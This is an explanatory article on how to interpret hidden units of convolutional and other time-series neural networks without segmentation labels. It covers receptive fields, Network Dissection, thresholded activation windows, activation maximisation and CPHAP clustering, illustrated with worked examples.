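# Interpreting hidden units of time-series neural networks without segmentation labels

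## Hidden units, receptive fields and the labelled method used on images

A neural network that classifies heartbeats or forecasts electricity demand turns its input into an answer through several layers of intermediate numbers. Its hidden units compute those numbers, and interpreting a hidden unit means finding which patterns in the input raise its value. Since 2017, researchers who study image networks have had a standard procedure for this. They compare the parts of images where a unit is active with outlines that people have drawn around lamps, wheels and about a thousand other things, and they name the unit after the best match. Very few time series come with such outlines, so interpreting the units of a time-series network requires other evidence.

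### Units, nodes and activation maps

A time series is an ordered list of real numbers, usually measurements of one quantity at equal intervals, such as the voltage of a heart trace or the acceleration of a wrist. Several such lists side by side make a multivariate series. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for time series classification*, found that convolutional networks were the most common kind for classifying such data. Hidden units are also easiest to understand in a convolution.

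A convolution slides a filter, or kernel, along the series. The filter is a short list of weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, sums the products, adds a constant $b$ and applies a simple function $f$:

$$C_t = f(\omega \cdot X_{t-l/2\,:\,t+l/2} + b)$$

Here $X$ is the series, $\omega$ the filter and $l$ its width. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Three weights of 1/3 give a moving average. Sliding weights of −1, 0 and 1 along the series 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 gives 1, 3, 2 and 0, so the output is positive where the series rises and zero where it is flat. Where the series falls, the sum is negative and ReLU turns it into zero, so this filter responds only to rises.

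In a real network, training adjusts such weights to improve the network's answers. The pattern that a filter ends up responding to is a by-product of training, so someone has to discover it afterwards.

The output of one filter is itself a time series (1, 3, 2, 0 in the example), called the unit's activation map. The unit is the whole channel, meaning one filter with all the values it produces, and a node is the unit's value at one position. Cho, Chang and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* because they needed a word for the single elements of what image researchers call a unit.

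A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position, so a unit that responds to a rise at step 20 responds equally to an identical rise at step 700. It therefore makes sense to look for the pattern a unit responds to and to pool evidence from different positions. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each time step, so its units may respond differently to the same pattern at different positions.

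A layer has many filters, and each filter in the next layer takes all of their activation maps as input. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) proposes a fully convolutional network as a simple baseline. Its three layers have 128, 256 and 128 filters, so even this simple baseline has 512 units to interpret. Many networks also have pooling layers, which shorten an activation map by replacing each short run of values with its average or maximum.

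### The receptive field

A node in the first layer depends on exactly as many time steps as its filter is wide. A node in the second layer depends on several first-layer nodes, each with its own stretch of input, and so on upwards. The stretch of input that can influence a node is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its length $r$ from the design of the network alone:

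$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the kernel width of layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the kernel moves between one output and the next. A pooling layer counts as a layer with its own width and stride. A kernel of width $k$ covers $k-1$ nodes beyond the first, and the distance in input steps between neighbouring nodes in the layer below is the product of all earlier strides, so the layer widens the receptive field by $k-1$ times that distance.

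When every stride is 1, each layer simply adds its width minus one. Cho and colleagues applied their method to a ResNet, a deeper design that they took from Wang and colleagues, with three blocks of three convolutions each. They give the pattern lengths for its nine layers, and kernels of 15, 11 and 7, repeated three times with stride 1, reproduce every one of them:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
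|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel width | 15 | 11 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Steps added | 14 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Receptive field | 15 | 25 | 31 | 45 | 55 | 61 | 75 | 85 | 91 |

A ResNet also has shortcuts that add the input of a block to its output. These shortcuts do not change the receptive field lengths, because a node with several paths to the input has the receptive field of its longest path. The formula also holds for the other kernels that Cho and colleagues tried. Widths of 8, 5 and 3 give lengths from 8 in the first layer to 40 in the ninth.

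Strides greater than one enlarge receptive fields quickly. The same group's plainer network for a dataset of hand gestures also has kernels of 15, 11 and 7, but adds pooling of width 8 after each of the first two convolutions. Assuming the pooling stride equals the pooling width, as is usual, a node in the third convolution has a receptive field of 542 steps, about six times that of nine layers without pooling. Each series has 945 steps, so a receptive field this wide does little to identify which part of the gesture mattered.

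Similar arithmetic gives the position of the window. If the ResNet pads its input equally at both ends, the ninth-layer node at step 200 depends on steps 155 to 245. The window for the node at step 10 would cover steps −35 to 55, so the network fills the 35 missing steps with padding, typically zeros. Nodes near either end of a series therefore depend partly on padding as well as measured values.

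The receptive field is also an upper limit on the input that can influence a node. Steps near its centre have more paths through the network to the node than steps near its edges, so they influence it more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in image networks this influence follows a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the theoretical field. A 91-step window therefore includes every step that could have driven a node, and probably many steps that did not.

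For two other families of network the formula gives no useful answer. A recurrent network goes through the series one step at a time and carries a state forward. Its update has the form

$$I(t) = f(W_{in}X(t) + W\,I(t-1))$$

where $X(t)$ is the new input, $I(t)$ the vector of hidden values, and $W_{in}$ and $W$ are tables of weights. Each entry of $I$ is a cell, and each cell is a unit with one node per time step. Since $I(t-1)$ depends on $I(t-2)$ and so on back to the start, the receptive field of a node is the entire past. Cho and colleagues left recurrent networks out for this reason, as the recursion makes the role of a single unit hard to analyse. Such networks are not a relic, though: Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, count the recurrent TiRex family among the current leaders in forecasting.

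Most of the other leading forecasters are transformers. They usually cut the series into short, non-overlapping patches and turn each patch into a token, a vector of numbers. The idea spread from PatchTST, the model in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022). Most modern time-series foundation models follow it, according to *Timestral* (2026), the report on a recent family of forecasting models. One exception is the original Chronos, which sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins and treats the bins as words (*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, 2026).

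In a patch model, a unit is one coordinate of the token vector and has one node per patch. For a series of 2,048 steps, a unit has 256 nodes if each patch is 8 steps long, and 32 if each is 64. Because each node covers a whole patch, its timing is less precise than a single step. Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens, reduces this precision much further. In a bidirectional model such as Chronos-2, every token can receive information from every other token. In a causal model such as TimesFM, a token can receive information from its own patch and all earlier ones. After the first attention layer, the input that influenced a node may therefore lie far outside the node's own patch.

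### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues treat each unit of an image network as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing, and score the accuracy of its outlines. The method requires no further training, only a trained network and a large set of images in which people have already marked what is where.

That set is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which merges five earlier collections. It covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work. The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, while scenes and textures have one label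 for the whole image. A program assigned the colour labels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black.

For a unit $k$ the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Take the unit's values at all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Each unit has its own threshold, since some units run at much higher values than others.
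3. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the image. Deep layers have coarse maps, so this step places each node's value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the pixels between by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked region is the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare the mask with the human mask $L_c(x)$ for every concept $c$.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area that two masks share by the area that they cover together:

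$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Both sums run over the dataset before the division, so a unit gets one score per concept rather than an average of per-image scores. The sums leave out images that have no label in the concept's category, because an image without texture labels gives no evidence about textures. If a unit marks 10,000 pixels, the lamps in the data cover 20,000, and the two overlap on 3,000, the score is 3,000 / 27,000, or about 0.11.

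Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, they name the unit after the one with the highest IoU. They summarize a layer by counting the different concepts that have a detector in it.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 per cent of their area, but it is well above chance. A unit that marks 0.5 per cent of all pixels at random would score about 0.0025 against a concept of the same extent, a sixteenth of the cut-off. The rule also penalises common concepts, because a mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels cannot have an IoU above 0.04 with a concept that covers more than an eighth of them. The exact value is a convention, and Bau and colleagues report that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

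A more serious limit is that the method can only test units against the concepts labelled in Broden. A unit that responds selectively to any other concept gets a poor score, which can't distinguish it from a unit that responds to nothing recognisable.

### Class labels and segmentation labels

The same formula could score a unit on time series, with time steps in place of pixels and duration in place of area, against a mask that marks, for example, where each wave of a heartbeat begins and ends. But most time-series datasets have no such masks, so Network Dissection cannot be used on them, as Cho and colleagues note. People recognise a wheel on sight, agree on what to call it and can trace its edge. Cardiologists can do something similar with a heart trace, but most stretches of sensor data have no agreed name or obvious edge. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of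 Time Series Classification* (2025) makes the more general point that people do not understand time series intuitively in the way they understand images and text.

Many time series have class labels, which apply to a whole series, for example by identifying a recording as gesture 3. The UCR Archive consists of series with such labels. Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Enhancing deep learning models for time series classification via knowledge distillation* as the largest benchmark repository of time-series datasets. A segmentation label applies to a single time step. *A Network Science Approach to Granular Time Series Segmentation* (2025) also uses the term dense labelling, because every step in the series receives a category. Segmentation labels take much more work to produce. The gesture dataset of Cho and colleagues has 3,582 training series of 945 steps each, which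 makes 3,582 class labels against nearly 3.4 million labels for time steps. In practice, an annotator would mark boundaries rather than single steps, but would still have to decide where in each series something starts and stops.

Class labels can serve as crude masks, with every step of a gesture-3 recording marked "gesture 3", but they work poorly when there are few classes. Network Dissection does roughly this with scenes, and there it can work because each of the 468 scenes takes up a small part of the data. Suppose instead that there are eight equally common gestures, and that a unit's most active 0.5 per cent of steps all fall within gesture 3. This is the best possible match, but the class covers an eighth of all steps, so the IoU is only 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, and the unit does not pass. With two equally common classes, the best possible score is 0.01. Even where a class label shows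 which gesture excites a unit, it cannot show whether the unit responds to the first flick of the wrist, the turn in the middle or the pause at the end.

Some time series do have a label for each step. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 592 of them from eight datasets, far more than any earlier benchmark in its comparison. Their lengths range from 240 to 56,251 steps. The labels name states of the underlying process, such as walking or running, so they are useful for interpreting a unit with a long receptive field. They are less useful for a unit in the first layer of the ResNet above, whose receptive field is 15 time steps. Such a unit may respond to the jolt of a single footfall, while the label "walking" covers thousands of time steps containing many footfalls. The segment boundaries are also uncertain, and Chavelli and colleagues chose their main measures partly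 because these tolerate small shifts in where a segment begins.

More annotation would only partly help. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, observe that concept labels for sequences are rare and expensive, but they consider a circular problem more serious. Annotators need to know where segments begin and end to identify the meaningful patterns in a signal, but they need some idea of which patterns to expect before they can place those boundaries.

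## Finding the inputs that excite a unit

Without labels, the first evidence about a hidden unit comes from inputs that give it a high value. One way to find them is to run real series through the network and cut out the stretches where the unit is most active. The other is to generate a series by changing its values little by little until the unit's value stops rising. Real stretches show what excites the unit in practice, but they also contain whatever else was happening at the time. Generated series can leave out these unrelated details, but they may look like nothing a sensor would record.

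### Cutting windows from real series

Cho and colleagues give each unit its own threshold, as Network Dissection does, but set it lower, so that 5 per cent of the unit's values exceed it. For unit $k$ in layer $j$, with values $a_{j,k}$, the threshold $T_{j,k}$ satisfies

$$P(a_{j,k} > T_{j,k}) = 0.05$$

In any one series, the highly activated nodes are those above the threshold. If $A_{j,k}$ is the unit's activation map and $N_{j,k}$ its number of nodes, then

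$$\mathrm{HAN}_{j,k} = \{\, i \in [1, N_{j,k}] : A_{j,k}[i] > T_{j,k} \,\}$$

The highly activated period, or HAP, is the union of the receptive fields of these nodes. It contains every time step that could have influenced at least one of them.

A small example shows what the threshold does. The filter −1, 2, −1 compares each value with its two neighbours, so it responds to spikes. Here it slides along a series with a small spike and a large one:

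| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 0 | |
| After ReLU | | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | |

With a threshold of 4, only the node at step 7 is highly activated, and the period covers steps 6 to 8. This leaves out the small spike, so anyone who sees only the selected window could conclude that the unit detects only tall spikes. With a threshold of 1, the period covers steps 2 to 4 and 6 to 8. These two windows show that the unit responds to spikes of any height and that its value is twice the height of the spike.

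The same filter also outputs 6 when a series jumps from 0 to 6 and stays there. The windows that excite it most can therefore include both spikes and jumps, which is one reason to sort windows by shape before describing a unit.

### Which windows to look at

Cho and colleagues use a 5 per cent threshold, ten times the share that Network Dissection uses, and give no reason for the figure. On their gesture data, a unit with one node per time step has about 3.4 million values. A 5 per cent threshold selects about 169,000 of them, and a 0.5 per cent threshold about 17,000. The 0.5 per cent threshold gives clearer examples but leaves out weaker responses, like the small spike above. The 5 per cent threshold also includes windows that only partly match the unit's pattern.

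Another drawback of using a fixed share, such as 5 per cent, is that it selects nodes even for a unit whose values hardly vary. A node above the threshold has a high value for that unit, but that value may not affect the network's answer.

A unit with ReLU may be zero at more than 95 per cent of its nodes. No threshold then satisfies the definition exactly, and the closest one, zero, selects every node with a positive value. *Research on Complex Activity Recognition in Industrial Domains* (Yoshimura, 2023), a thesis that includes work on wearable accelerometers, leaves out the zeros and sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean of the remaining values. If those values follow one half of a bell curve, about 5 per cent of them exceed the threshold. Yoshimura notes that a unit that responds only to very special signals may need the 99th percentile instead, and that a single threshold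 may not suit a unit whose values form several clusters.

Some researchers rank the inputs instead of using a threshold, then look at the top few. The highest-ranked inputs can be atypical, though. In *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021) studied a network that predicts a person's sex from EEG, the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. They ranked real recordings by how strongly they activated the network's two output units. Some of the highest-ranked recordings did not look like brain activity. One had strong drifts, probably from eye movements.

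Truong and colleagues then summed the activations over all of each person's recordings and took the 20 highest-ranked people in each category. The average frequency spectra of these people were easier to read. Correctly classified men and women differed at all frequencies, and most of all near 10 Hz. But averaging also hides the drifts, and the network may be using eye movements to make its prediction. When an odd example ranks at the top, it is worth checking how many others share the oddity before discarding it.

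Looking at windows from all levels of activation protects against both problems. The program in Schlegel and Keim's *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (2024) draws each series as a row of coloured pixels, next to the activations of a chosen layer and the network's prediction. It shows a hundred series at first and can sort them to group rows with similar activations. When Schlegel and Keim sorted a car-engine dataset, some groups had visible patterns in both the activations and the series, while in others the series looked like noise. Someone studying a single unit could sort windows by the unit's activation and look for the level at which the common pattern disappears.

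Near-duplicate windows can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the ninth layer of the ResNet described earlier, each node has a receptive field of 91 steps, and neighbouring nodes share 90 of them. If a slow pattern keeps the unit above its threshold for 30 steps, it produces 30 almost identical windows, so the top 20 windows may all show the same event. Cho and colleagues remove some of the overlapping patterns when they draw their results. A simple rule is to keep only the node with the highest activation in each unbroken run above the threshold, and to limit how many windows come from one series or one person.

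Many networks receive normalised series, for example with the mean of each series subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation. A series of ten steps with a single spike of height $h$ and zeros elsewhere has a standard deviation of $0.3h$. After normalisation the spike stands 3.3 above the rest whatever $h$ was, and the filter −1, 2, −1 always gives about 6.7 at the spike. If each series is normalised separately, the network therefore receives the same input whether the spike was large or small. Plots of a unit's exciting windows in the original units would show spikes of many sizes and suggest that the unit tolerates differences in size, when normalisation had removed those differences before the series reached the network.

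### Windows as long as the series

This method works best in shallow layers, where windows are short. In the ninth layer of the ResNet, 5 per cent of the nodes is an average of about 47 per gesture recording. If these nodes are consecutive, their period covers 137 of the 945 steps. If they are scattered, just 11 well-spaced nodes can cover the whole recording, so the period no longer identifies any part of it.

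Deeper networks have this problem even with a single node. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) gives a receptive field of 343 steps for a ten-block version of InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier whose blocks apply filters of several widths in parallel. If the network pads both ends equally, a node depends on 171 steps on either side of it, so in a series of up to 172 steps, every node's window is the whole series. The phone-sensor recordings in Cho and colleagues' other dataset are 128 steps long, so each window from a ten-block InceptionTime would be a complete recording. In a 500-step series, one window can still cover more than two-thirds of the input.

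When a unit's receptive field covers the whole input series, the window shows which series excited the unit but not which part of the series did. Grouping the windows, as MultiVISION does, then amounts to grouping whole inputs. Holzapfel and colleagues report the same difficulty with DenseNet121, another deep network, and their method groups the network's activations instead. In a recurrent network, the receptive field is the entire past, so interpreting its units requires other evidence.

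There are ways to find the important part of a long window. Truong and colleagues used reverse convolution, which starts from a real recording and works backwards from one unit:

1. Run the recording through the network and set the activations of all other units in the same layer to zero.
2. Pass what remains back through the transposed filters of each layer. This restores the size of the layer's input, but not its exact values.
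3. At each pooling layer, put the values back where the maxima were, using positions saved on the way up.
4. Replace negative values with zero and continue down to the input.

The result is the same size as the original recording, and the parts that contributed most to the unit's value stand out. Output units have no such filters, so Truong and colleagues computed how strongly each input value affects the unit and smoothed over the least influential 30 per cent. Both procedures explain one recording at a time, so someone still has to compare many results to find what they have in common.

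### Generating an input

Some features of real windows may always occur together, however many windows one collects. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a unit whose most exciting pictures all contain both a cat and a basketball, so one cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to the cat, the ball or the two together. In a walking recording, the jolt of the heel may always come just before the swing of the leg, so a window that contains both is ambiguous in the same way.

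Activation maximisation avoids this by building the input from nothing. It keeps the trained weights fixed and treats the values of the series as the quantities to adjust. From a random or simple starting series $x$, it computes the gradient, which gives for each time step how much the unit's value $a(x)$ would change if that input value rose slightly. It then moves every value a small distance in the direction that raises $a$:

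$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Activation maximisation uses gradients to change the input, much as training uses them to change a network's weights. It works for any unit with a gradient. It usually finds only a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, so different starting series can lead to different results. For a convolutional unit, one must also choose what to maximise, such as the value of one node or the average over the whole activation map.

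Without further restrictions the procedure may never settle. For the filter −1, 2, −1, the gradient over a node's three inputs is the filter itself, so every update adds a little more of the shape −1, 2, −1, and the series grows without limit. A penalty on large values stops this. If one maximises $\omega \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, where $\omega$ is the filter, the best input is

$$x^* = \frac{\omega}{2\lambda}$$

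The filter determines the shape of the best input, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ determines its size. For this unit, the simplest possible, the best input is a spike with a dip on each side. The real series above had no dips, and the data may not contain any, so even a correct optimum can differ from every input the unit receives in practice.

The results are less clear in deeper layers. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research in which unrestricted optimisation favours fast, unrealistic oscillations. Yoshimura knew of no thorough study of the cause. The usual remedies come from image research. A norm penalty keeps values small, and a total variation penalty, $\sum_t |x_t - x_{t+1}|$, discourages jagged series by summing the absolute differences between neighbouring values.

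Truong and colleagues combined the two and also shifted the input randomly between updates. The series hardly changed after about 400 updates. They generated inputs for 100 filters in each of the six convolutional layers of their EEG network and examined their frequencies. The inputs for the first layer had no clearly dominant frequency. Those for deeper layers had more activity between 4 and 8 Hz and around 10 Hz, two well-known ranges of brain rhythms. Some filters in the fourth and fifth layers behaved differently above 25 Hz. Truong and colleagues could not tell whether the network used these frequencies as evidence or to recognise faulty recordings.

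### Accelerometer networks

Yoshimura gives the most detailed account of activation maximisation for hidden units of time-series networks. The networks recognised activities such as cycling and climbing stairs from one second of acceleration data, or 30 values per sensor axis. Each had three convolutional layers of 64 units, with receptive fields of 5, 9 and 13 time steps. Yoshimura trained them on the public datasets DSADS, which has 19 activities, and MHEALTH, which has 12.

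Plain activation maximisation failed badly. In one example, the unit's activation was about 15 times the upper end of its usual range on the training data, and the generated acceleration reached 10 G. In images, one can limit every pixel to the range from 0 to 255. An accelerometer also has a physical limit, but ordinary movement stays far below it. Yoshimura tried a tighter limit of 1.5 G, which covers about 95 per cent of the training values, and still got extreme activations. A single limit cannot suit every unit, because some units are much more sensitive to the size of the input than others.

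Yoshimura therefore limited the unit's activation instead of the input. The threshold is the one described above, two standard deviations above the mean of the non-zero values. It serves two purposes:

- The extreme activation penalty takes all nodes above the threshold and subtracts their average excess from the quantity to maximise.
- Activation clipping replaces every node value above the threshold with the threshold itself before averaging over the map.

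Clipping the filter's output keeps the procedure from raising the average by endlessly exaggerating the pattern. With a threshold of 4, the filter −1, 2, −1 reaches its limit on a plain spike of height 2, and a taller spike doesn't increase the output. The procedure can then raise the average only by finding more places where the pattern fits.

To measure how realistic the generated series were, Yoshimura took the most active part of each one, a segment the length of the unit's receptive field, and compared it with the training data. The score is the mean squared difference from the closest 1 per cent of training windows, averaged over units. It excludes generated series above 10 G, which counted as failures. The table gives the results for DSADS, with the average number of failed units out of 64 in brackets.

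| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter after each update | none left (64) | 3.24 (35.2) | 1.53 (36.8) |
| Norm and total variation penalties | 9.96 (2.4) | 4.88 (1.6) | 1.44 (24.6) |
| The same, with a penalty on input size | 8.06 (1.8) | 3.84 (1.4) | 1.62 (22.8) |
| The same two penalties, with the extreme activation penalty | 6.64 (0.6) | 3.21 (1.4) | 2.01 (22.2) |
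| The same two penalties, with clipping | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| The same two penalties, with both | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Clipping accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The extreme activation penalty leaves large errors when used alone and adds little when combined with clipping. The same holds on MHEALTH. The remaining error is still not small, since a mean squared difference of 0.49 corresponds to about 0.7 G per time step in data that mostly stay within 1.5 G. The generated series resemble real movement much more than before, but still only roughly.

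The optimiser's settings also affect the result. An earlier report on the same project, *行動認識ニューラルネットの理解に向けたActivation Maximizaionの活用に関する検討* (Yoshimura, Maekawa and Hara, 2020), used a starting step size of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 and reduced it faster. Far fewer units failed, at most 5.8 out of 64 on average. How unrealistic an optimised input looks therefore depends partly on how far the optimiser was allowed to increase the unit's activation.

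With both limits in place, the series generated for first-layer units were slopes and flat lines. Those for third-layer units were more complex, including repeated patterns and slopes with fast jagged movement on top. Yoshimura also placed the generated series on a two-dimensional map, with similar series close together, and compared networks of different sizes trained on MHEALTH. Accuracy improved little beyond 16 units per layer. The patterns learned by the network with only four units were near the centres of the clusters of patterns from larger networks, which suggests that the extra units mostly learned variations.

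### Sequence Dreaming

All of these series had only 30 values per axis. *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* reports that earlier attempts to optimise the values of a series directly used series of about this length, and did not work well on EEG recordings, which can have thousands of values. A longer series gives the optimiser more values to adjust, and so more ways to raise the activation without producing anything recognisable.

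Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024) present a method called Sequence Dreaming in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*. It maximises the score of a class, but the same optimisation could apply to the value of a hidden unit. They tested it on FordA, a two-class set of engine recordings with 500 values per series, using a ResNet that classified 95 per cent of the test series correctly.

Instead of the highest possible score, Sequence Dreaming aims at a chosen target. It minimises

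$$\frac{|S_c(x) - S_c(T)|^2}{|S_c(T)|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \lVert x \rVert_\alpha^\alpha + \lambda_\beta\, TV(x,\beta) + \lambda_{sm}\, SM(x)$$

where $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for the series $x$ and $S_c(T)$ is the target score. The second term punishes large values, especially when $\alpha$ is high (they tried 4 to 6). $TV$ is total variation with the differences raised to the power $\beta$, so a higher $\beta$ punishes sudden jumps more. $SM$ is the average absolute difference between neighbours, which does not depend on the length of the series. The method also blurs the series, keeps its values within limits and adds noise when progress stalls. It starts from a real series, usually the one whose activations are closest to the average. A target in the middle of a class gives a typical example, and a more extreme target gives an exaggerated one.

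The results looked smoother than those of simpler versions. Schlegel and colleagues checked them with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point lies from the average of a dataset, allowing for correlations. For the first class, the activations of real series had distances from 0.11 to 5.18, and the activations of the typical example from Sequence Dreaming had a distance of 1.63. But the example's own values had a distance of about 124 million from the real series, while no real series had a distance above 56.

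The second comparison exaggerates the difference. Neighbouring values in an engine recording are closely related, so real series hardly vary in some respects, such as fast zigzags, and even a little variation of this kind counts as an enormous number of standard deviations. Schlegel and colleagues doubt that this is the best way to compare series. Still, the two distances together show that a generated series can produce ordinary activations inside the network while being very unlike the data.

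### Unrealistic optima

Schlegel and colleagues suggest that their network has learned more abstract patterns than the visible shapes of the recordings. The distances fit another explanation just as well. Training mostly constrains a network's response to inputs like its training data, so a strong response to very different inputs may be an accident of the weights that never affects a real prediction. Naming a unit after such an optimum would describe its behaviour on inputs it never receives.

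People often notice this problem in pictures, because a dog with nine eyes or a field of coloured static is obviously not a photograph. It is harder to notice in an acceleration curve, where an extra wobble leaves the curve looking much like any other. Schlegel and Keim point out that judging explanations of time series by eye takes a lot of effort without expert knowledge of the data. Even experts would need to know the sensor well, since real recordings also contain drifts and other faults.

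The penalties can also mislead, because a total variation penalty produces smooth series whether or not they excite the unit more. An earlier method, which adjusts the frequency content of a series instead of its individual values, tends to produce repeating waves. Schlegel and colleagues found that its results stayed much closer to the real FordA recordings, but they warn that a network may recognise a class by structures that are not periodic. A property of the optimum is more believable if it still appears with a different penalty and from several starting series.

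The safest way to use a generated series is to search the data for real segments that resemble it. Yoshimura's realism score already includes this search, since it finds the real segments closest to each generated series. One generated slope matched a segment from climbing stairs, and a horn-like shape matched one from cycling. If the real segments also excite the unit, the generated series has captured a pattern that the unit responds to in real data. If they do not, or if nothing in the data is close, it is better to rely on the real windows.

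Little has followed for time series. *L2GTX* (2026) notes that most explanations of time-series classifiers still concern single predictions and that methods for describing a whole model are comparatively rare. Newer work on activation maximisation is mainly about images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a version that breaks an image down into waves, fixes the strength of each wave and changes only how they line up, which keeps generated images closer to natural ones. The same restriction would be easy to apply to a series, but it would suit some units better than others. It would not rule out noise, because random noise can have the same mix of frequencies as a single spike. If a unit responds to one particular frequency, the generated series would not reveal which one, because the strength of every frequency is fixed.

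A single optimized input may not show everything that excites a unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) addresses this problem for learned features in image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps. The same feature can be active early and late in this process for different reasons, so the method finds up to three peaks in each feature's activity and generates a separate image for each peak. Similarly, a time-series unit that responds to both spikes and jumps needs a separate optimized input for each.

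## Grouping the exciting windows into typical shapes

The second convolution in the gesture network of Cho and colleagues has about 118 nodes per recording, so a 5 per cent threshold leaves each of its units with roughly 21,000 exciting windows, too many for a person to look through. Clustering programs group similar windows so that a person needs to look at only one typical shape per group.

In 2005 Keogh and Lin showed that clustering all the windows of a time series works poorly, because the typical shapes it gives hardly depend on the series. Methods for hidden units cluster only the windows that excite a unit, which removes part of this problem.

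### CPHAP

Cho and colleagues named their method CPHAP, short for clustered pattern of highly activated period. For each layer, it pools the exciting windows of all units, since these windows have the same length, and clusters them.

The clustering algorithm is a self-organising map, here a grid of 8 by 8 cells. Each cell holds a model window $m_c$ that starts with random values. At each step of training, the program takes one real window $x$, finds the cell $b$ whose model window is closest, and moves that cell and its neighbours on the grid towards $x$:

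$$m_c \leftarrow m_c + \alpha\, h(b,c)\,(x - m_c)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $h$ is largest for the winning cell and shrinks with distance from it on the grid. Because neighbouring cells move together, they end up with similar shapes. Each real window then belongs to the cell with the closest model window, which gives 64 groups.

A group's pattern is the mean of its windows at each time step. Cho and colleagues call the variance at each step the uncertainty and draw it as a shaded band around the mean. Windows without a distinctive shape end up in groups with very wide bands. When the method assigned windows from new recordings to these groups, the ones that fitted badly differed from the mean at steps where the band was already wide. The band therefore shows how much the windows vary, not the probability that someone has misread the unit.

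Cho and colleagues also tried k-means, a Gaussian mixture and k-shape. K-means assigns each window to the nearest of $k$ centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its windows. A Gaussian mixture treats the windows as samples from several bell-shaped distributions. K-shape slides windows against each other before comparing them and ignores differences in scale. Cho and colleagues chose the map because its means looked representative and its layout shows which groups are similar. However, they compared the algorithms only by plotting the results.

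In the ResNet, one first-layer unit responded to sharp falls and another to sharp rises. Units in the fourth and fifth layers responded to a W shape, while the typical shape for a seventh-layer unit was a U. Cho and colleagues conclude that higher layers smooth complex patterns, but averaging the windows in a group could also turn a W into a U. If the two dips of the W are 30 steps apart and a group contains copies of it at 30 consecutive offsets, the mean has a single broad trough even though every window contains a W. Plotting a few individual windows from the seventh layer would show which explanation is right.

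When the time series is audio, one can listen to the windows. On the method's project page, *Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Nodes*, the part selected from a recording of the word "happy" sounds like "ae".

### Units with several groups

A unit's windows usually fall into more than one group. For one second-layer unit in the gesture network, they fell into groups 3, 9, 10, 11, 12, 16, 17 and 18. If the groups are numbered row by row from zero, these eight form a single connected patch on the map, so the unit may well respond to one pattern with variations. A mixed unit, which responds to several unrelated patterns, would have windows in distant parts of the map.

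The filter −1, 2, −1 from the previous section is a simple mixed unit because it responds equally to the spike 0, 3, 0 and the jump 0, 6, 6. If the two windows fall into different groups, both shapes are visible. If they fall into the same group, the mean is 0, 4.5, 3, which is neither a spike nor a jump. The variance at the last step is then 9, a sign that the group contains different shapes.

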